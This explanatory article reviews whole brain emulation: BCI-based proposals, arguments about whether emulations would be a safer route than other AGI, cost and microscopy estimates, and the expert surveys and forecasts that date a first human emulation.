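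So far, AI has helped researchers interpret brain recordings much more than the recordings have helped them improve AI. The best systems for decoding speech from brain activity include models that learned language from ordinary text or audio, and the systems perform much worse without those models.

*Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017) claims that BCI trials could advance "strong" AI, meaning human-like general intelligence. It proposes connecting a patient's brain to an artificial one through implants that both record and stimulate. For example, if a stroke had cut the link between the areas for movement and touch, signals would travel from the movement area to its artificial counterpart, on to the artificial touch area, and then into the real touch area. Doctors would try different designs for the artificial part and keep those that improved the patient's perception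 or behaviour, so the patient's brain would in effect help to train the emulation.

The article is a hypothesis and reports no trial. It estimates that at least 840 neurons are needed, based on dividing the cortex into about 180 areas, assuming that surgeons can reach two thirds of them, and recording seven neurons in each reachable area. A table in the same article gives 500 instead. Neuralink's implant already has more electrodes than either figure, but they are all in one region. The proposal also requires recording and stimulating the same individual neurons for the patient's whole life, whereas today's electrodes lose the signal from cells over time and each pulse affects hundreds of cells.

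Testing designs on a patient would also be slow. At one test a minute for eight hours a day, a patient could try about 175,000 designs a year. A design with just 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million versions, which would take six years to test in full. A good search method would skip most of them, but the results would still be hard to interpret, because patients adapt to their devices. If a patient's movement improved, the artificial part might be working like a brain, or the patient's real brain might have learned to compensate for a part that wasn't. The proposal is more plausible as a treatment for strokes, where it matters less which explanation is right.

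### Would an emulation be safer than other AI?

If emulations can't compete on cost, the main reason to build them would be safety. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of people thought that emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. The reasoning is that a kind and fairly clever person should become a kind and fairly clever emulation, whereas an AI built from scratch might have strange goals and unknown abilities.

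Byrnes suggests that such emulations might think about AI safety for what felt to them like centuries, or that governments might allow emulations and ban every other form of AGI. The memo's speed estimate counts against the first idea, because at five times human speed, a century of thought would take 20 years.

The safety argument also requires an accurate copy. The memo notes that changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Slightly wrong update rules could alter the person, as long-term drug use can, without making the emulation incoherent, so its makers might not notice. Byrnes worries that researchers who understood the cortex but not the hypothalamus could produce someone as intelligent as the original but without the social instincts that made the original safe. He thinks even this emulation might be useful for a minute or so, long enough to ask it what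 felt wrong and correct the model.

Making an emulation more intelligent would add to the uncertainty. Giving it a much larger memory or cortex would change it more than any drug changes a person, and nobody could check the result against the original, because the original never had those abilities. Competition would also reward such changes. If one company ran faithful emulations and another freely redesigned its own, the second would probably have more capable minds that were no longer very human.

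Even a perfect copy of a person would be only as trustworthy as that person. Plenty of people are cruel, and some who behave well might stop if they could copy themselves or gain power over everyone else. According to the memo, developers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they put far more effort into testing the model. An emulation would be easier to inspect than a living brain, since a computer could record every spike, but people would still have to work out what the spikes meant.

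One answer is to emulate a group, so that its members could restrain one another as people do now. But somebody would have to choose the members. A group chosen for wisdom would not represent humanity, and many people would object to giving it such influence. The emulations would also need protection, because anyone with a private copy could mistreat it unnoticed.

Emulations might also be useful as objects of study, even if they did no work. A review of Byrnes's post suggests that an AI could study an emulation to learn what humans value. The memo replies that researchers can already question living people without destroying their brains, and that language models have learned a lot about human values from text. A single emulation would also reveal only one person's values.

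All of these uses need time in which nobody builds a more powerful AI instead. The memo therefore considers a world that has agreed to stop developing AI, and asks whether funding emulation research now would help. Suppose that the agreement has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, that an emulation takes $T$ months to build, and that the funding makes it ready $\Delta$ months sooner. The funding matters only if the agreement collapses within those $\Delta$ months, and the chance of this is about

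$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

The chance that the money makes the difference is highest when $h = 1/T$, because a very stable agreement would last long enough anyway and a very unstable one would collapse before any emulation was ready. The memo assumes that $T$ is 12 months and that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, so the chance is at most 0.9 per cent. If the money saved three months, the maximum would be about 9 per cent, but the world would still have to stop developing AI first.

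## When do experts expect a human brain to be emulated, and why do they disagree?

Most published dates for the first human emulation range from just before 2040 to about 2125. Forecasters disagree about neuroscience and about whether AGI will arrive first and speed up the work. They also have different kinds of emulation in mind and assume different budgets.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They wrote to researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The table shows the median years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species.

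| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

An emulation here meant a digital brain that matches the original's internal causal processes so closely that nobody could tell their responses apart. This definition requires copying a particular individual's brain, which is harder than building a generic brain model.

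The date for humans is less precise than it looks because respondents had to choose from a list of years, and the next options after 2095 were 2125, 2150 and 2200. People whose best guesses were 2112 and 2135 would both have picked 2125.

The survey's respondents also considered whether emulation is possible in principle, imagining an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemical fixatives and then stored at very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that the brain's structure, together with recordings from other animals of the same species, would be enough for an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own cells.

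Respondents were more divided than these medians suggest. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from such a brain, answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, on either side of the 41 per cent median. Expertise doesn't seem to explain this split. Memory researchers gave a median of 30 per cent and conference participants 50, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

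The dates and the probabilities don't fit together well. Going by the medians, neuroscientists are 90 per cent confident that a human emulation will exist by 2200, but only 62 per cent confident that even a full scan and detailed recordings could yield an emulation in theory. Some respondents may have given dates on the assumption that emulation is possible. If they all did, the overall chance would reach 50 per cent only when the conditional forecast reached 81 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.62), somewhere between 2125 and 2200. Still, only 10.3 per cent of respondents put the chance of ever achieving a human emulation below 10 per cent.

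The survey's response rate was 12.1 per cent among memory researchers and 7.3 per cent among conference participants, and 230 people, under 6 per cent of those reached, finished the questionnaire. The respondents were probably not just emulation enthusiasts, because the invitation mentioned memory but not emulation and offered a gift card worth $75 or $20.

All three researchers have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra is at the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preserving people after death. McKenzie researches preservation methods, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of the idea. People who want to preserve brains now would hope for roughly this result, a distant date with a fair chance of success, but the questions are public and don't seem to push respondents towards it.

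### Other dated forecasts

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects a well-validated model of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse model could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and adds that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the human model as late as the 2090s. The Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it describes the survey that Schons led, so it isn't independent support.

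Anyone can enter predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus. In October 2025, its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a combined estimate of November 2073 from 173 forecasters.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, has suggested a much earlier date for a human emulation. He presented a plan at a workshop near Oxford in May 2023, summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue with three other people, quotes him as saying that the plan might produce human uploads before 2040 "given unlimited funding". The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Eon Systems, the company behind the simulated fly, planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Sandberg, by contrast, built a statistical model in 2014 to estimate when a human emulation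 might arrive.

| Forecast | What would exist | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | A copy that responds just as the original would | Human: 2125 (median) | None stated about money or AI |
| Asimov Press (Schons), 2026 | A generic brain model | Fly or fish: about 2029 to 2034; mouse: 2030s; human: late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Enough money, and success at each earlier stage |
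| Metaculus, October 2025 | A human brain emulated "in full" | November 2073 | None |
| Sandberg, 2014 | A one-to-one model of a human brain's function | 2064 (median) | Emulation is possible, and computers become powerful enough |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | A human upload | Before 2040 | Unlimited funding |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | An emulated mouse brain | By about March 2028 | The company meets its own target |

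Sandberg's model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats this many times. In each of 100,000 scenarios, an emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

The program picks a level of detail and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, then extrapolates the price of computing until that budget buys enough hardware. It assumes that serious work on scanning and neuroscience starts at a random time within 30 years. Scanning then takes a decade, give or take a decade, while the time needed for neuroscience varies much more.

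Half of the successful scenarios fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 per cent come before 2040. When Sandberg used another dataset of past computer prices, the median moved only to 2059, but the share before 2040 rose to 10 per cent. The chance of an early emulation is therefore much less certain than the median date.

Hardware arrives last in 56 per cent of Sandberg's scenarios, which now looks doubtful. The figures in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* imply that renting enough processors to run one detailed emulation for a year would cost about $350 million, already within his range of budgets. That leaves scanning and neuroscience as the likely bottlenecks, and he admits that his estimates for both are his own guesses.

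Which obstacle is overcome last also affects how much warning people would get. If it were computing, emulated mice would appear well before an emulated human. A late breakthrough in neuroscience could instead come suddenly, after decades of apparent stagnation, when computers could already run many copies of an emulated brain.

### What would count as success?

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modellers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. He gives no date for the further step of making a copy with a particular person's memories. His estimate of the late 2040s and the neuroscientists' estimate of 2125 are therefore for different achievements. If his generic model arrived at the late end of his range, in the 2090s, the extra work of copying an individual could account for the roughly 30 years between then and 2125.

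The tests of success differ too. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* requires an emulated human to be "functioning, lasting, sane", so a model that becomes incoherent after a minute would not count. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions, has stricter rules about evidence. Its question *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* requires the developers to publish their methods and at least two independent groups to confirm the result.

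Eon's standard is much looser, since its chief executive counted a fly model that can't learn as an upload. Nobody is likely to have mapped a whole mouse brain by 2028, but by that standard the company could still announce an uploaded mouse that year with most of its wiring guessed. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* calls the timetable ambitious, "to put it mildly", and notes that researchers needed nine years to map part of the mouse's visual system.

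### How much detail, and how much money?

Dalrymple argues that an emulation can ignore most of what is inside a cell. People react so quickly that chemicals have time to diffuse only across the tiny gap of a synapse. Everything else involved must therefore be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. In his view, an emulation must still account for the proteins in those membranes, which turn neurotransmitters into electrical signals. He suspects that at least dozens of kinds of these proteins behave very differently, and is about 70 per cent confident that they will be an obstacle.

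A commenter on the dialogue objects that most of the thought that people care about takes minutes rather than seconds, and may depend on slower changes in synapses. At the Foresight workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet argued that an emulation must also include glia, the brain's supporting cells, and that nobody has adequate models of what they compute. Dalrymple estimates about a 30 per cent chance that glia will be an obstacle.

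How much detail is needed has a huge effect on cost. To label many proteins, researchers would have to use expansion microscopy. The dialogue's estimate assumes that the brain and spinal cord, expanded 11 times in each direction, fill about 1.9 cubic metres, and that a microscope covers $10^{-14}$ cubic metres a second. Finishing in ten years, or about $3.2 \times 10^8$ seconds, would take

$$\frac{1.9}{10^{-14} \times 3.2 \times 10^{8}} \approx 600{,}000\ \text{microscopes}$$

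At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. But if a synapse's size and the type of its cell revealed which proteins it contains, X-rays from particle accelerators could do the imaging much faster. The dialogue's estimate for that equipment is about $3 billion, a fortieth as much, assuming a tenfold improvement in speed. Biologists don't yet know whether size and cell type do reveal the proteins. Researchers could investigate this by labelling the proteins in small samples from each brain region and checking whether size and cell type predict them.

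Few forecasters say how much money they expect the field to get. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), everyone who works specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI puts funding for such work in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, paying for the 600,000 microscopes would take 4,000 years. Dalrymple's date is therefore a claim about what people could do with enough money, whereas the neuroscientists predicted what people will do.

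Funding could also change abruptly. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a convincing emulation of an insect or a young fish. If that worked, investors might be more willing to spend $1 billion on a mouse, so an early success or failure could move the date of a human brain emulation by decades.

### Does the forecast assume AGI first?

Suppose two people agree completely about the neuroscience, and both expect a human emulation five years after AGI. One expects AGI in 2032 and the other in 2050, so they predict emulation in 2037 and 2055. New evidence about AI might bring their dates closer together, but a new connectome wouldn't.

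In the second half of 2026, the combined estimates on Metaculus were September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI. The weak version must pass tests that include a Turing test, a maths exam for university applicants and an old video game. The stronger version must also pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car. Passing these tests would not show that an AI could run a neuroscience laboratory, so AGI by this definition might not speed up emulation much.

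The 2026 memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It estimates that emulation would then take a year or more, assuming superintelligence. Metaculus forecasters are much more doubtful. Asked *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, they gave it a 4.5 per cent chance, up from 1.5 per cent in December 2024.

These views are compatible if AGI is much weaker than superintelligence, or if nobody uses it to emulate a brain. People might not prioritize building tens of thousands of microscopes to copy a human brain if they already had machines that could do an emulated human's work more cheaply.

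Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.5 per cent chance that mind uploading would come before AGI, and in October 2025 about a 1 per cent chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The second forecast excludes futures in which neither emulation nor AGI arrives by 2060, because the question would then have no valid answer. These figures are a poor measure of how hard emulation is, because even a straightforward ten-year project would finish too late if AGI were four years away.

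Dalrymple's plan would also have produced an upload only after AGI, unless it went faster than he promised. The title of his 2023 talk, *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*, implied AGI around 2033, and he promised an upload in the late 2030s.

Questions about a future without AGI give a better idea of what forecasters think of the neuroscience. In December 2025, Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* stood at 38 per cent, but very few people had placed bets. Daniel Eth, who has published on emulation, arrived at a much lower figure in a comment there. He put the chance of an emulation before AGI and before 2053 at about 1 per cent, and the chance of no AGI by 2053 at about 40 per cent:

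$$P(\text{emulation by 2053} \mid \text{no AGI by 2053}) \approx \frac{0.01}{0.40} = 2.5\%$$

Eth says he used to be far more optimistic. He cites Byrnes's argument that evolved cells affect one another in many ways that modellers would struggle to identify.

The neuroscientists' answers are closer to his estimate than to the market's. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for dates without mentioning AGI, so many respondents may have pictured research continuing at roughly a human pace. The respondents' median date for a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation was 2075, which implies a chance below 10 per cent by 2053.

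AI short of AGI would also help, but Schons doubts it will change his dates much, because so many steps are physical and have to happen in order. For example, a 20-year project might spend eight years analysing images and fitting models, and 12 preparing tissue, scanning and running experiments. If AI made the analysis and fitting ten times as fast, the project would still take 12.8 years.

The dialogue about Dalrymple's plan likewise describes image analysis as the easiest part to speed up, and organising the manufacture and repair of all the microscopes as the hardest. Automating that organisation would take something close to superintelligence. Anyone who expects such an AI soon has reason to give much earlier dates than Schons, even if they agree with him about the biology.

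### How have earlier predictions turned out?

In 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told an audience in Oxford that his field could build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain. The Human Brain Project, a European programme he helped found, ended in 2023 without emulating a human brain.

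How wrong Markram was depends on the definition of success. The team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, only five years after his deadline, but it had to guess the individual connections. Nobody is close to meeting the standard that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues used.

Predictions about the worm have also been too optimistic. In 2011 Dalrymple, who was then trying to emulate *C. elegans*, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still unsolved in 2020. In a later dialogue, he listed finishing the worm among the projects he would start with a billion dollars. The neuroscientists' median prediction for a worm emulation is 2045, 59 years after biologists published the worm's wiring.

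Schons replies that the worm is a misleading test because its body makes it unusually hard to record from. When it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its width every second, and researchers can record less than a third of its neurons. That is a fair explanation for the delay, but forecasters didn't anticipate it, and emulating a mouse or a human could bring other unforeseen difficulties.

At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought that scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. About a year and a half of those five years remains, and the largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution so far is a cubic millimetre. The microscopes for a whole brain would cost billions, even if they ran faster than anyone has demonstrated.

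Some mapping estimates, however, have proved too cautious. The dialogue's estimate of 600,000 microscopes would fall to about 90,000 at the speed the LICONN team has since published. PATHFINDER could also make proofreading a mouse brain far cheaper than in the Wellcome Trust's 2023 plan. Schons found emulation absurd when he read that plan, but changed his mind largely because of such advances.

In these few cases, researchers have so far been better at speeding up brain mapping than at turning the maps into working emulations. Forecasters who extrapolate from connectomics will therefore tend to give earlier dates than those who extrapolate from attempts to emulate the worm.
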